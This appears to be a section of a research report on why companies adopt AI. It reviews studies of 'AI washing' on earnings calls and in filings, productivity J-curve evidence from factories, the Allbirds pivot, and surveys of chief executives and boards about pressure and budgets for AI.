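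Investors have sometimes rewarded companies just for changing their names. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001) studied companies that switched to internet-style names in 1998 and 1999. Their shares rose about 74% more than expected over the ten days around the announcement. The gain was about as large for companies with little internet business as for those with a lot, and the researchers found no sign of a later reversal. A new name costs any company about the same, so by Spence's reasoning it should have given investors no information. The name changes took place during a stock market boom, when investors were unusually eager for anything to do with the internet, so they are weak evidence of how investors treat AI claims.

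### Admired companies also attract reporters

The findings on reputation and pay are correlations, and the causation could partly run the other way. A reporter who needs an example of a modern company may call one that people already admire. A board may pay its chief executive more because the company is admired and rivals want to hire its leader.

Staw and Epstein dealt with part of this problem. Coverage was not associated with high profits, as it would have been if reporters had just written about winners. They also controlled for each company's earlier reputation, which removes much of the lasting difference between famous and obscure companies. But a new influence could still affect all the measures at once. For example, a company might hire an energetic chief executive who starts a quality programme, gives interviews and negotiates a good salary. Coverage, reputation and pay would all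 rise, even if the quality programme caused none of the increase.

The companies in Wang's study that gained reputation without investing in the technology are the most informative cases, because the technology itself can't have raised their standing. But reporters may have sought views on the new technology from companies that were already well regarded, and those companies' reputations may already have been rising.

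Even if adopting the techniques did bring executives admiration and pay, Staw and Epstein could not say whether executives adopted them for those rewards or received the rewards by luck. They recommended surveying executives about their motives and directly observing how companies decide.

### Bought and left on the shelf

In Wang's study, companies that invested in the innovations performed worse financially than their peers the following year, but better by the third. By then, most of the eight innovations had become part of how the companies worked, whereas many companies had abandoned quality circles with little benefit. The later gain is the best evidence in this older research for adopting early and learning by use, but it depends on people using what the company has bought.

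Companies often acquire a technology without putting it to work. In *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation*, Fichman and Kemerer (1999) define the "assimilation gap" as the difference between how many organisations have acquired a technology and how many have put it to work. Millbrook's 400 licences would give everyone access to the assistant in October, but deployment would rise only as departments began to use it for regular work, perhaps years later. Fichman and Kemerer found significant gaps for two database and programming technologies and a very large one for CASE tools, software meant to help programmers design, write and document their programs. They expect large gaps where a technology is hard to learn, and where its value grows with the number of other users. In the second case, a company may buy because it expects everyone else to, so high sales can lead still more companies to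 buy something that few people use.

Kemerer (1992), in *How the Learning Curve Affects CASE Tool Adoption*, quotes a study which found that, a year after their introduction, 70% of CASE tools and techniques were never used and only 5% were widely used, but not to capacity. Kemerer blamed this partly on wrong expectations. Managers expected the tools to make no difference at first and then to help, but the first projects usually went worse than before because people were still learning. Disappointed managers gave up before the tools could help.

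Nobody had good data on how long productivity stayed low after teams adopted CASE tools. Forecasts of how long users would take to regain their old productivity ranged from about six months to more than two years. One trade publication told managers to expect half the usual productivity for six months, the usual level for the next six, and a gain of 30% to 50% after that. On those figures, a team loses three months' work in the first year and needs another six to ten months to make it up.

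### The productivity J-curve

Economists have found a similar dip on a much larger scale. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?*, steam took nearly 50 years to show up in productivity statistics during the American industrial revolution. Productivity also grew slowly for the first 25 years after the development of the electric motor and the internal combustion engine, before the pace of economic expansion doubled for a decade from 1915. In the original theory of the productivity J-curve, much of the dip is measurement error. Companies spend heavily on retraining people and redesigning work, and the statistics record this spending but not the valuable know-how it creates. Measured productivity growth is therefore too low while companies build the know-how and too high once they start to use it.

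McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for the productivity J-curve in American factories and concluded that the early losses were real. Their data come from government surveys for 2017 and 2021, before generative AI, and cover uses such as machine vision for spotting defects and software that predicts equipment failure. Plants that used AI one standard deviation more than others in 2021 were 1.3% less productive, after the researchers controlled for size, equipment, management and other technology. These plants also held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, which is consistent with reorganizing their work.

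A second method, which compares plants according to whether their managers reported a lack of AI expertise, gave a loss of 44%. This estimate applies to about 3% of the sample, the plants where that expertise determined whether they adopted AI. Few plants can have lost that much, so the figure is better evidence that AI hurt some early adopters than of how much it hurt them. An earlier version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025) claimed "causal evidence" of a J-curve, while the December draft describes its findings as consistent with one.

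The evidence for the upward part of the curve comes from following firms over time. Firms that used more AI in 2017 had lost about 2% in productivity since 2012, but from 2017 to 2021 their sales, employment and output per worker grew faster than those of other firms. These results cover only firms that survived, so any that AI had ruined would be missing, which makes the recovery look better than it was. McElheran and colleagues also could not tell when, or whether, the gains made up for the losses.

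The J-curve gives executives with disappointing results a convenient excuse, because it predicts poor early results for good and useless investments alike. The assimilation gap is a way to check whether the excuse holds. If hardly anyone at Millbrook uses the assistant and no department has changed how it works, the company is not doing the learning that would lead to the later gain, so it has no reason to expect one.

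Some of the factories also had trouble finding uses for AI. When asked what was preventing or delaying their use of it, 43% of plant managers named cost, 28% named difficulty identifying use cases, and 12% named a lack of expertise. In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that larger plants and those with well-organised production management were more likely to use AI, but that a plant's earlier productivity did not predict whether it used AI.

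Older plants had the largest losses. McElheran and colleagues attribute roughly half of the loss at plants at least 25 years old to good management habits they gave up as they adopted AI. These plants cut back especially on having front-line workers review performance figures and on making sure those workers knew the production targets. Those habits had helped managers use what workers knew about problems on the line.

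## Company statements compared with hiring and share prices

Wang found that large companies gained a better reputation when the press linked them to a fashionable technology, even if they had not invested in it. With AI, researchers can check more closely by comparing what listed companies say on recorded quarterly earnings calls with the job histories many employees publish and with share prices, which react within days. A company that says more about AI than its staff could be doing may be AI washing, or overstating how much AI it uses or builds.

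### Counting words and jobs

Li (2025), in *AI Washing*, compared what 721 listed American firms said about AI between early 2016 and mid-2024 with the people they employed. Li wanted to study firms that use AI in their business, so the sample excludes technology firms, which may only sell it. Millbrook would be excluded because it is a software company. Li also excluded firms that had never mentioned AI and firms with fewer than 100 employees in the job data.

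What a firm says is its "AI talk". Li took it from the prepared remarks that open each call and ignored the answers to analysts' questions, so it reflects what executives chose to bring up. Because the vocabulary kept changing, Li drew up a new list each year of the 100 terms used most like "AI". ChatGPT then read the passages that contained these terms. Li kept a passage only if the company was currently investing in AI, was doing the work itself and needed employees with AI skills. From what was left,

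AI talk = 100 × (sum over all terms of occurrences × similarity to "AI") / (number of words in the remarks).

What a firm has done is its "AI walk", which Li calculated from employees' résumés:

AI walk = 100 × (current jobs whose descriptions contain an AI term) / (all jobs with descriptions in the previous quarter).

Suppose a furniture maker's executives speak 5,000 words and say "artificial intelligence" three times, and the term has a similarity score of 0.8. The firm's talk is 100 × (3 × 0.8) / 5,000, or 0.048. That puts it close to the top 5% of the sample, because in more than three-quarters of cases a firm said nothing that passed the filter. If 8 of its 2,000 jobs mention AI, its walk is 0.4. That is about average, but the typical firm had far fewer such jobs, because a few firms with many AI specialists pull the average up.

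Li checked the measures against patents. When a firm's walk, as measured by the job data, was one standard deviation higher, the firm filed roughly 25% more AI patents in the next quarter. When its talk was higher, it filed slightly fewer. The job data therefore capture real work on AI, at least the kind that leads to patents.

### Talkers hire, but not because they talked

Firms that talked more about AI than other firms also employed more AI staff over the following two years. But these firms were larger, held more cash and spent more on research, and firms like that hire AI specialists anyway. Li removed these lasting differences by comparing each firm only with itself at other times, and found that after a firm had talked about AI more than usual, it employed no more AI staff than usual.

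Both results can be true, as a hypothetical example shows. A bank mentions AI on every call and has 5% of its workforce in AI jobs, while a grocery chain never mentions AI and has no such jobs. Between the two firms, the one that mentions AI more also has the larger share of AI jobs. But if the bank then doubles its mentions and its share stays at 5%, there is no link between mentions and hiring within the bank over time.

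Li's estimates are precise enough to rule out all but a very small effect on AI hiring. A one-standard-deviation increase in talk about AI is about three more mentions in the furniture maker's remarks. That increase in any one of the previous eight quarters could plausibly have added less than half an AI job at a firm with 2,000 jobs.

Within firms, talk about AI predicted AI hiring before 2019 but not afterwards. This may be because empty claims became more common. But a firm that has already built its AI team can describe it truthfully without hiring anyone else, and Li's filter kept only statements about current investment. Li's later conference poster, also titled *AI Washing*, defines talk as plans for future in-house work and still reports no link to later hiring, which is harder to explain by existing teams. The poster counts 246 cases up to mid-2022 in which a firm talked about AI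 and then hired no AI staff for two years. Some of those plans may have been sincere but failed or lost their funding.

### What investors paid for

Li also looked at share prices in the three days around each earnings announcement. Firms with one standard deviation more AI talk had higher returns, after adjusting for overall market movements. The paper's text gives the difference as 0.25 basis points (0.0025%), but the scale of the numbers in the table suggests 0.25 percentage points, a hundred times as much, and the poster gives 0.2%. For a company worth $1bn, a 0.25% gain is $2.5m. Having more AI staff made no detectable difference to returns over the same three days.

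The later returns depended on whether the firm had any AI staff. The figures below combine Li's estimates for the two groups, with controls for size, profits and other characteristics.

| Time after the earnings announcement | Extra return per standard deviation of talk, firms with some AI staff in the next year | The same, firms with none |
|---|---|---|
| Three days around it | +0.25 points | +0.13 points |
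| 180 trading days | +0.87 points | about zero |
| 270 trading days | +1.47 points | −0.57 points |
| 360 trading days | +1.39 points | −1.16 points |

The difference between the two groups is statistically significant only at 270 and 360 days, and only with the controls. Investors may therefore have penalised empty talk after a year or more, but the evidence is fragile. The evidence that they were fooled at the start is also weaker than it appears. The estimated three-day gain for firms without AI staff is half that for the others, but it is too imprecise to show whether investors discounted their talk. The table is also labelled as pairing each return with talk from the previous quarter. If the label is right, part of the gain came well after the call.

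Professional investors seem to have been more sceptical. Among the 98 funds Li identified as specialising in AI companies, more held a firm's shares when the firm talked more about AI, but this link disappeared if the firm had no AI staff to match.

In *Research in Commotion*, Soto (2025), an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, found that AI buzzwords alone were not associated with significantly higher share returns. Soto studied earnings calls at 4,589 American firms, including technology firms, and counted mentions of "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". Soto also measured how closely each call's language resembled the abstracts of leading computer science papers from the previous three years. Calls that were one standard deviation closer to the abstracts were associated with first-day returns 0.24 percentage points higher. The gain remained after 30 days but had disappeared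 by 60.

Li's filter had already removed passing mentions, so Li's result for talk doesn't necessarily contradict Soto's result for buzzwords. Investors in both studies responded to claims that sounded specific, but a well-briefed executive can sound specific even when the claims are false. Soto found that growth in capital spending was about one percentage point higher for roughly a year after calls with such claims, so at least some firms went on to spend money. Productivity did not rise in the three years that followed.

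Share prices swung more in China. Wen and Guo (2026) studied about 2,300 listed Chinese firms outside finance and information technology from 2018 to mid-2025 in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*. They counted AI terms in company reports and presentations, and gave them more weight when an AI model rated the text as overselling the accompanying charts. To measure action, they combined patents, spending on software and data, and the share of pay that went to technical staff. As in Li's study, how much a firm talked about AI did not predict its own later investment. Among firms that had trouble raising money, more talk was followed by slightly less investment.

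A one-standard-deviation increase in the Chinese measure of talk was associated with a short-run return about 1.2 percentage points higher. The 180-day return associated with the same increase was about 7 percentage points lower among firms that talked a lot and then invested little than among other firms. Wen and Guo describe the short run as a few days around an earnings announcement in one place and as three to six months in another, so the size of the early gain is hard to compare with Li's.

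They also classed 12.4% of their observations as AI washing, meaning that the firm was in the top 30% of its industry for talk and in the bottom half for investment over the following year. If talk and investment were unrelated, about 15% of observations would meet both conditions by chance. Heavy talkers were therefore a little more likely than other firms to invest, and the 12.4% must include many firms that were not trying to deceive anyone.

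### Chief executives who gain most from a higher price

If executives talk about AI to raise the share price, those with the most money at stake should talk about it the most. Li calculated how many dollars each chief executive's wealth would change if the share price rose by 1%, and compared the top fifth of executives with the bottom fifth before and after the release of ChatGPT.

The two groups had followed similar trends in the year before the release. Afterwards, talk of AI rose by about 0.9 standard deviations more at the firms whose chief executives had the most at stake, equivalent to nearly three extra mentions in the furniture maker's remarks. This gap appeared about two quarters after the release. The share of AI staff rose by less than 0.1 standard deviations more at those firms, and the difference was no longer statistically significant once Li added controls.

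This is consistent with executives signalling to investors, but chief executives with valuable shareholdings probably also run large companies. Li controlled for company size, but ChatGPT may have changed what large companies could do with AI, or how often investors asked them about it. A large shareholding also gives an executive a reason to want AI to work. In Stein's model, managers gain from a temporarily high share price only on shares they will soon sell, but Li counted executives' shares whether or not they planned to sell them.

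Share offerings come closer to isolating the motive, because a company about to sell new shares benefits immediately from a high price. According to Li's poster, firms sharply increased their AI talk on earnings calls held within a week of an upcoming offering, without increasing their AI staff. The market rewarded this talk about seven times as much as it did at other times. Belief in AI alone would not explain the timing, but a plan to spend the proceeds on AI could, since the company would have to describe the plan before it could afford the staff. To tell whether a company was funding AI or only trying to raise its share price, one would need to know what it did with the money.

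### Firms that buy their AI

Li's measures provide little information about companies that buy AI tools. The filter discarded passages in which executives said they were working with another company on AI. A firm that gave every employee an AI assistant and hired no specialists could have an AI walk of zero, however useful the assistant was. Buying AI also became much easier towards the end of the period Li studied, so a firm may have needed fewer specialists to make the same claim honestly.

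*The AI Disclosure Paradox* (Karasan, 2026) counted reports of AI in use, whether the firm had built or bought the system. The study covers 33,064 official filings from 2017 to 2025 by companies that were in the S&P 500 at some point in those years. A keyword search found 26,279 passages about AI. Karasan classed a passage as a report of use only if it named a technology and its purpose, and stated that the company was using it or had finished deploying it. "We use machine learning to route customer requests" would qualify, but a plan to build such a system would not.

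A small language model did the first sorting, and it missed almost half of the reports of use. Karasan corrected the totals with a sample of 1,000 passages that a person had checked, partly with help from another AI model. After the correction, the comparison looks like this:

| Per 100 filings | 2017–2022 | 2023–2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages about AI | 29 | 185 | 6.3-fold |
| Reports of AI in use | 7.6 | 24.9 | 3.3-fold |
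| Reports of use as a share of all AI passages | 26% | 13% | (fell by half) |

Reports of AI use more than tripled, but other kinds of AI talk grew faster, which Karasan calls dilution. If firms had been replacing action with talk, reports of use should have become rarer. In annual reports, the average number of AI passages rose from just over one to more than eight, of which about one and a quarter described AI in use.

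Little of the sixfold rise in AI talk came from announcements of future projects. Most of it fell into a broad category of general or unclear statements, which includes warnings about risk. A company that warns investors that AI could hurt its business is not boasting, and it may have a legal reason to do so. The rise is therefore poor evidence that hype grew by the same amount.

The yearly figures suggest that talk about AI grew before reported use did. In 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, AI passages rose from 44 to 71 per 100 filings, while reports of use stayed at about 9. Reports of use then rose to 25 in 2024 and 39 in 2025. Firms could have adopted AI before they knew what to do with it and found uses later, as in the bet on learning by use. They could also have felt pressure to have something to report. Karasan did not test the delay statistically and could not check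 whether the systems existed or did any good. Several passages may also describe the same system.

### Reasons to say less

In economic theory, firms also have a reason to understate their AI investment, a practice researchers call "AI hushing". If Millbrook found that AI could predict which clinics were about to cancel, announcing it would alert its two rivals to that use. The more closely the firms compete, the more valuable the secret is.

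In *Caught up in the AI rat race*, Ju (2025) worked out when competition should lead to AI washing and when it should lead to AI hushing. Pressure from rivals makes a firm invest more in AI. If talking about AI attracts investors and deters competitors, the firm may increase its talk even faster than its investment, which is washing. If the firm is worried about its secrets, it may increase its talk by less than its investment, or even talk less than before, and both count as hushing.

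To find out which was more common, Ju ranked each firm against its peers from one to ten by how much it said about its existing AI investments, then by the share of its employees with AI skills. The difference between the two ranks shows whether a firm says too much or too little compared with the others. Ju measured competitive pressure by how much rivals had spent on research over five years relative to the firm's own spending.

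When pressure was one standard deviation higher, the gap between a firm's ranks for AI talk and AI staff widened by about 0.8 of a place towards overstatement. Firms under pressure increased both, but their talk rose further. Because pressure and overstatement could share a cause, Ju also used research tax credits in other American states, which lead rivals there to spend more but don't directly affect the firm. The result was the same.

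Ju found that, on average, pressure moves firms towards saying too much about AI. The effect was stronger among firms far ahead of their peers in AI and among those far behind. Firms that are behind may want to hide it, while leaders may want to discourage competitors from trying to catch up. Imitation could explain part of the result, because a firm that sees its rivals spending heavily may start making similar claims before it has any results. Some firms keep quiet and may be using AI well, but a count of announcements would miss them.

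Ju's ranking of AI investment depends on staff with AI skills, so it has the same problem with bought tools as Li's.

### Lenders and governments as the audience

Lenders, like shareholders, can reward talk about AI. Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing*, studied what listed Chinese firms paid to borrow between 2015 and 2024. They used each firm's AI patents, size, profits and industry to predict how often its annual report would mention AI. They classed a firm as AI washing if it mentioned AI more often than predicted, on average, over the years before 2021.

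Before 2021 these firms borrowed more cheaply than the others, by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, when the average borrowing cost was about 1.7% of a firm's debt. They were also more likely to receive government subsidies for innovation. In 2021 China's new Five-Year Plan made AI a national priority. Afterwards, these firms' borrowing costs rose by 0.13 to 0.19 percentage points relative to the others, which removed much of their advantage.

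Xu and colleagues argue that the plan led lenders to pay more attention to AI and to check companies' claims against their patents. The increase was larger where managers owned more of the company and where more financial analysts followed it. However, average borrowing costs in the two groups had started to converge the year before the plan. A firm that used AI from outside suppliers would also have mentioned AI often and held few patents, so Xu and colleagues may have classed some honest buyers as washers. Lenders might have charged those firms less because they were well run.

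If the explanation is right, executives can have reasons to display AI even at a privately held company. Millbrook's chatbot, for example, could be meant to impress its bank or an official who awards grants.

### A shoe company becomes an AI company

The most extreme recent case is Allbirds, a maker of wool sneakers that was once worth more than $4bn. On 15 April 2026, days before it was due to close for good, the company announced that it would move into AI computing infrastructure. Its shares ended the day up 582% (Bloomberg Law, *Allbirds Pivots to AI From Sneakers and Shareholders Love It*, 2026). Wahba (2026) reports in *From wool sneakers to GPUs* that Allbirds had no history in that business, and places the announcement among efforts by other companies, including Walmart and United Airlines, to win over investors by promoting their use of AI.

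*Allbirds shares jump over 400% on plans to pivot to AI* (Reuters, 2026) described a $50m financing agreement between Allbirds and an institutional investor. Allbirds planned to spend the money on graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI models, and to rename itself NewBird AI. *Allbirds renames itself Smartbird in AI pivot* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by mid-June the company had chosen the name Smartbird instead, hired a new chief executive and doubled the financing to $100m, but had no customers or data centres.

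The jump looks like the gains companies made in 1998 and 1999 by adopting internet-style names. But a percentage can mislead when a company is worth very little. McGraw Hill's *Allbirds Laces up to Take on AI in Dramatic Pivot* (2026) cites a CNBC headline that put the added value at $127m. If that figure and the 582% describe the same rise, Allbirds had been worth about $22m beforehand. Investors also learned that day that a company about to close would continue, with new funding worth more than twice its market value. That news would have justified some of the rise even if the new business had not been AI.

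Allbirds also told investors openly that it was starting something new, which a company can do without overstating what it has. The case is good evidence that investors were eager for AI in April 2026. It is much weaker evidence of why a healthy company would add AI to a product that already sells, because Allbirds had almost nothing left to lose.

### False claims and the law

In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, took action against two investment advisers, Delphia (USA) and Global Predictions, accusing them of overstating how they used AI to give investment advice, as Ju recounts. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, said that day that companies "should say what they're doing, and do what they're saying."

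Ju found that shareholder class actions over AI washing were concentrated among firms whose talk about AI was furthest ahead of their AI staffing. This suggests that the gap between the two ranks reflects real overstatement, although a lawsuit is only an accusation and shareholders are more likely to sue after losing money. In China, Xu and colleagues found that firms they classed as washing were more likely to commit regulatory violations later, though not necessarily ones involving AI. Regulators were no more likely to send these firms inquiries at first, but were more likely to two years later.

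These cases can address only part of this behaviour, because a regulator has to show that a statement was false or misleading. Most of the AI passages that Karasan counted were too general for that. Once Millbrook launched its chatbot, it could truthfully say so, and no rule against false claims would require it to find out first whether clinics wanted one.

If a lawsuit goes far enough, the company may have to hand over internal messages, and executives may have to explain under oath what they believed when they made the claim. This evidence, which earnings calls cannot provide, would help distinguish an executive who was misleading investors from one who was too optimistic.

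### Motives behind the words

A rise in the share price shows that a reward was available, but not that an executive was seeking it. The timing of AI talk is better evidence of motive. Companies talk about AI more in the week before they sell shares, and imitation does not easily explain this because rivals have no obvious reason to make their own announcements that week. Budget rules do not explain it either. The release of ChatGPT is a less useful test because it changed the technology, investors' mood and rivals' behaviour at the same time.

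A firm's record with earlier fashions can also help. Wen and Guo found that the Chinese firms they classed as AI washing had also talked about blockchain and the metaverse more than others in their industry between 2017 and 2021, but showed no sign of having built businesses in either. A company that does this with three technologies probably hasn't just misjudged one of them. Its executives may be courting investors, or they may get carried away by whatever is new and lose interest when the work proves hard.

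None of these studies measured whether firms had looked for uses before adopting AI. Such searches seldom appear in the accounts, and companies rarely mention them. In Karasan's checked sample, less than 1% of AI passages before 2023 were about pilots or trials, and none were afterwards. In accounts and public statements, a company that had spent a year testing where AI helped would therefore look much the same as one that had gone straight to launch.

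## Surveys of boards and executives on pressure and budgets

In 2025 and 2026, several firms surveyed executives and directors about things that company accounts don't show, such as who pressed for a chatbot and whether anyone asked for money to look for better uses. Most of these firms sell AI software or advice, so they gain when executives feel behind and in need of help. The results also depend heavily on the wording of the questions.

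### Boards in a hurry

In *Split Decisions*, a March 2026 survey by the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group, 61% of 351 chief executives agreed with the statement "My board is rushing AI transformation". Only 7% agreed strongly, and about a fifth disagreed. More than half wished that their directors better understood the gap between AI hype and reality.

This kind of pressure could explain the order at Millbrook even if the stock market played no part. Directors read about AI and ask about it at every meeting, and the chief executive wants something to show them. This could also happen at a private company, and 76% of BCG's survey respondents came from private companies.

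The directors' own answers add little support. BCG asked 274 of them about the pace of AI adoption in their organisations and concluded that boards favour going faster. But it published the breakdown only for directors who were "uncertain" of their own AI knowledge. Of these, 40% thought the company was moving too slowly, 40% called the pace inconsistent and 20% thought it was right. Only 2% of directors described themselves as uncertain, so the group was probably five people, two of whom thought the company was too slow. That is too few to support BCG's suggestion that directors who know less about AI are more afraid of missing out.

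Directors disagreed in their written comments. One wanted the chief executive to be "more bullish on the transformational potential". Another advised, "Don't get pressured into the perception that you're falling behind".

Chief executives may also find it convenient to blame the board for their own haste. In BCG's January survey of 2,360 executives, *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026), 72% of the 640 chief executives said they were the main decision maker on AI, about twice the share of a year earlier. A board can pressure the main decision maker, who can still refuse. The Next Web's *Most CEOs think their boards are rushing AI* adds that the March survey recorded a difference in perception and could not show which side was right. Some of the boards may have been pushing a chief executive who was too slow.

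### Fear of losing the job

Three companies asked chief executives whether their jobs depended on AI, and between 50% and 80% said yes. BCG reported the lowest figure, and Dataiku's *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job* (2026) reported the highest. Dataiku, which sells software for managing AI systems, had the polling firm Harris Poll question 900 chief executives of large companies. Fortune (2025) reported on a similar Dataiku poll from a year earlier. WRITER (2026), which sells AI agents to businesses, surveyed 1,200 senior executives, including chief executives.

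| Survey | Chief executives | What they were asked about | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataiku, early 2025 | 500 in Europe and the US | Could lose their job within two years without measurable business gains from AI | 74% |
| WRITER, December 2025 to January 2026 | Those among 1,200 executives in Europe and the US | Fear they could lose their job if they fail to lead the company through the AI transition | 64% |
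| BCG, January 2026 | 640 in 16 markets | Whether their "job stability depends on getting AI investments and strategy right" by 2026 | 50% |
| Dataiku, February to March 2026 | 900 in eight countries | Job at risk by the end of 2026 if AI fails | 80% |

The second poll added countries in Asia and the Middle East, so the overall figures of 74% and 80% cover different sets of countries. Dataiku presents the rise as a sharp increase in pressure, but among American chief executives the share hardly moved, from 79% to 81%.

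All of these questions are about what happens if AI goes badly. A chief executive who bungled any large project might lose the job, so the answers don't show that AI worries executives more than a fall in sales. BCG compared AI with other sources of stress in a separate study. In *AI Isn’t Keeping CEOs Up at Night*, Michelman (2026) reports that getting bottom-line value from AI ranked ninth of 11 sources, well below growth, costs and the board's expectations. Only about a quarter of chief executives felt high pressure from stakeholders to deliver such value within six months. The ranking is more believable because BCG sells advice on AI, and greater fear would have made that advice easier to promote. However, some of the stress about the board's expectations may concern AI.

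In Dataiku's 2026 poll, 72% of American chief executives said their boards were pressing them for measurable results from AI, up from 61% the year before. The press release gives the global figure as 62% in one place and 67% in another. This kind of pressure gives an executive a reason to find out where AI works, unless the board wants results before a search could finish.

Many executives are also afraid of spending too much. Asked to choose, 65% of those in the 2026 poll worried more about over-investing while vendors compete and no leader has emerged, and 35% worried more about under-investing while they wait. Dataiku's product works with many vendors' systems, so the company benefits from a fear of choosing the wrong vendor. But BCG's January survey also found caution. Apotheker reports in *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* that 60% of the chief executives surveyed had deliberately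 slowed AI projects because they were worried about errors.

The January survey also contains some of the most direct evidence that executives sincerely believe in AI. BCG asked, "Which of the following best reflects how you feel about investing in AI?" In the United States, 52% of chief executives chose "confident AI will pay off" and 23% chose "pressured to act or risk falling behind". The figures were 44% and 26% in Britain, and 76% and 3% in India. Executives who felt both could report only the stronger feeling, and confidence is the more flattering answer. Even so, more would probably have chosen pressure if most had adopted AI against their own judgment.

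### Who decides about AI

Someone needs the authority to start a search for AI uses and to stop a project that fails. Pearl Meyer, a firm that advises companies on leadership and executive pay, asked about this authority twice in 2026.

*While AI Is Advancing, Leadership Systems Are Not* (Jayne and Thies, 2026) presents the first survey, which covered 108 people in February and March. *Boards say the C-suite owns AI strategy. The C-suite doesn't agree* (Gerut, 2026) reported that 90% of directors placed responsibility for AI with the top executives and their direct reports, while the executives split four ways. But only 11 directors took part, and Pearl Meyer had asked at which level of leadership managing AI currently required "the most attention and capability", so an executive could have chosen department heads because they had the most to learn about AI, while still knowing who makes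 the decisions.

In the second survey, from May and June, Thies and Jayne (2026), in *AI Execution Puts Executive Confidence to the Test*, asked 116 people whether their organisation "consistently has clear executive ownership for AI-related decisions". Among top executives 34% agreed, compared with 53% of directors and 57% of managers below the top level. If about as many people answered this question as answered a related one, the first two figures represent 12 of 35 executives and 10 of 19 directors, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The low figure for top executives still matters, because they should know whether anyone at their level owns these decisions.

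Brad Jayne, who worked on both surveys, told Gerut that leaders say "Just start using it" to employees without mentioning that they are "not exactly sure where to use it". His description closely fits Millbrook. Jayne was speaking from experience as an adviser, and companies that have no trouble with AI are less likely to hire advisers.

The second survey also asked leaders when they expected results. *Companies are spending trillions on AI* (Gerut, 2026) reports that about half were confident of significant gains within 18 months, and that the share was about the same at companies that had deployed AI widely, were still testing it or had not started. If leaders based their confidence on their own trials, it would probably change as the trials went on, so it may come from vendors, the press or other companies instead. With so few people at each stage, though, the survey could have detected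 only a large difference.

### Strategies for show

In WRITER's survey, three-quarters of the 1,200 executives said their company's AI strategy was "more for show" than for guiding its work. In the same release, 39% of executives said their companies had no formal plan to earn revenue from AI. That figure is less significant, because a company that uses AI to cut costs doesn't need such a plan.

The 75% is not a reliable measure of how many companies adopt AI for show. A company can have an empty strategy document while its employees put the tools to good use. The statement also doesn't specify whether the show is for investors, the board, customers or the company's own staff. And some executives may have been inclined to agree with whatever they were asked, because the same group agreed with many strong statements: 97% said AI had been beneficial, 48% called its adoption a massive disappointment,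 and 54% said it was tearing their company apart.

The mix of respondents matters too. WRITER's *The invisible crisis in enterprise AI* (2026) divides its full sample, which included 1,200 other employees, equally among six departments: sales, marketing, finance, legal, human resources and one it abbreviates as "CS". IT is not among them. The head of a legal department may call the AI strategy a show because it does nothing for lawyers.

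WRITER also had a commercial reason to want striking results. Workplace Intelligence, the research agency that ran the survey, published a *Case Study* in which a WRITER vice-president praises the agency for "driving lead velocity" (bringing in potential customers faster) and credits an earlier joint survey with 1.2 billion impressions in four weeks.

Other answers suggest that executives make AI decisions at least partly with investors in mind. In Dataiku's 2025 poll, 83% of chief executives said AI affected investor confidence. Gerut notes that share prices rose after Block, Meta and Oracle attributed job cuts to AI, which puts pressure on other chief executives to give the same explanation. Jayne had sometimes seen companies cite AI as the reason for changes "that may have come about anyway".

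### How companies divide the money

Companies in BCG's January survey expected to double their spending on AI, from about 0.8% of revenue in 2025 to 1.7% in 2026. BCG's figures included spending on technology, data, training and outside partners, among other things, but BCG did not report separate amounts for licences, process redesign or trials.

The BCG survey did ask chief executives what share of the AI budget went to AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) and what share went to training the workforce. The most committed 15%, whom BCG calls "Trailblazers", reported about 60% for each. Those shares add up to 120%, so either the two categories overlap or the answers are rough guesses. The other chief executives reported about a quarter for each. Training therefore seems to get substantial money, but these figures can't be used to work out how a budget is divided.

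Companies seem to underfund the redesign of work. In a BCG survey of 152 chief executives, *CEOs Are Starting to See Value from AI. Now Comes Execution* (Seppä, Berthion and colleagues, 2026), 55% said a failure to redesign jobs, workflows and incentives was limiting their financial gains from AI. Fewer than a third fully funded "people and change". The share was 44% among companies with large gains from AI and 24% among those with small ones. The funding may have contributed to the gains, but companies already making money from AI can also afford to spend more on people and change.

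Only 18% of these chief executives blamed "insufficient funding or investment discipline", the least common answer of seven. This counts against the idea that companies skip the search for uses because they have no money for it. It is weaker evidence about budget rules, because chief executives approve budgets and seldom have their own requests turned down. In Pearl Meyer's first survey, 34% of top executives put sufficient investment and resources among the three factors that mattered most to their readiness for AI, compared with one of the 11 directors.

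Paying for AI out of existing IT budgets could make a search for uses harder to fund. Verdantix's *Too Many Stakeholders Are Spoiling The AI Broth*, based on another 2026 survey, found that technology chiefs were more likely than other respondents to say that AI funding came from those budgets. Where it does, a manager who wanted a month to look for uses would be competing for money with repairs and upgrades that the company already knows it needs.

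None of these surveys gives a figure for exploration budgets; their closest questions are about pilots. In Pearl Meyer's first survey, 40% of respondents said their organisation was running structured trials, and another 31% described its use of AI as ad hoc. Seppä and colleagues found that 64% of companies pursued pilots. Many companies are therefore testing AI, but a pilot often begins after someone has chosen the tool and the task. Millbrook could have piloted chatbots from ten vendors without learning that its clinics' main problem was the card terminal.

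Seppä and colleagues describe one company that comes closer. It reviews its AI projects every 12 weeks, gives more money to those that work and takes it away from those that don't. These reviews provide the right to stop a project, which many companies lack. But each project must begin with a business case that the finance department has reviewed, so the company needs another way to fund the weeks before anyone knows what to propose.

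In its January survey, BCG asked what companies would do if their AI investments did not produce the desired financial results within 12 months. Only 6% said they would pull back. BCG presents the other 94% as committed to AI, but 70% of all respondents chose an option that combined staying the course with making strategic changes. Companies that would carry on regardless could have chosen this option, as could companies that would learn from use by dropping failed projects and trying others.

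### Investing before the value is clear

IBM came closest to asking executives whether they buy first and look for a use later. The IBM Institute for Business Value's *2025 CEO Study* (2025) surveyed 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries and territories between February and April 2025. Of these, 64% acknowledged that the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value.

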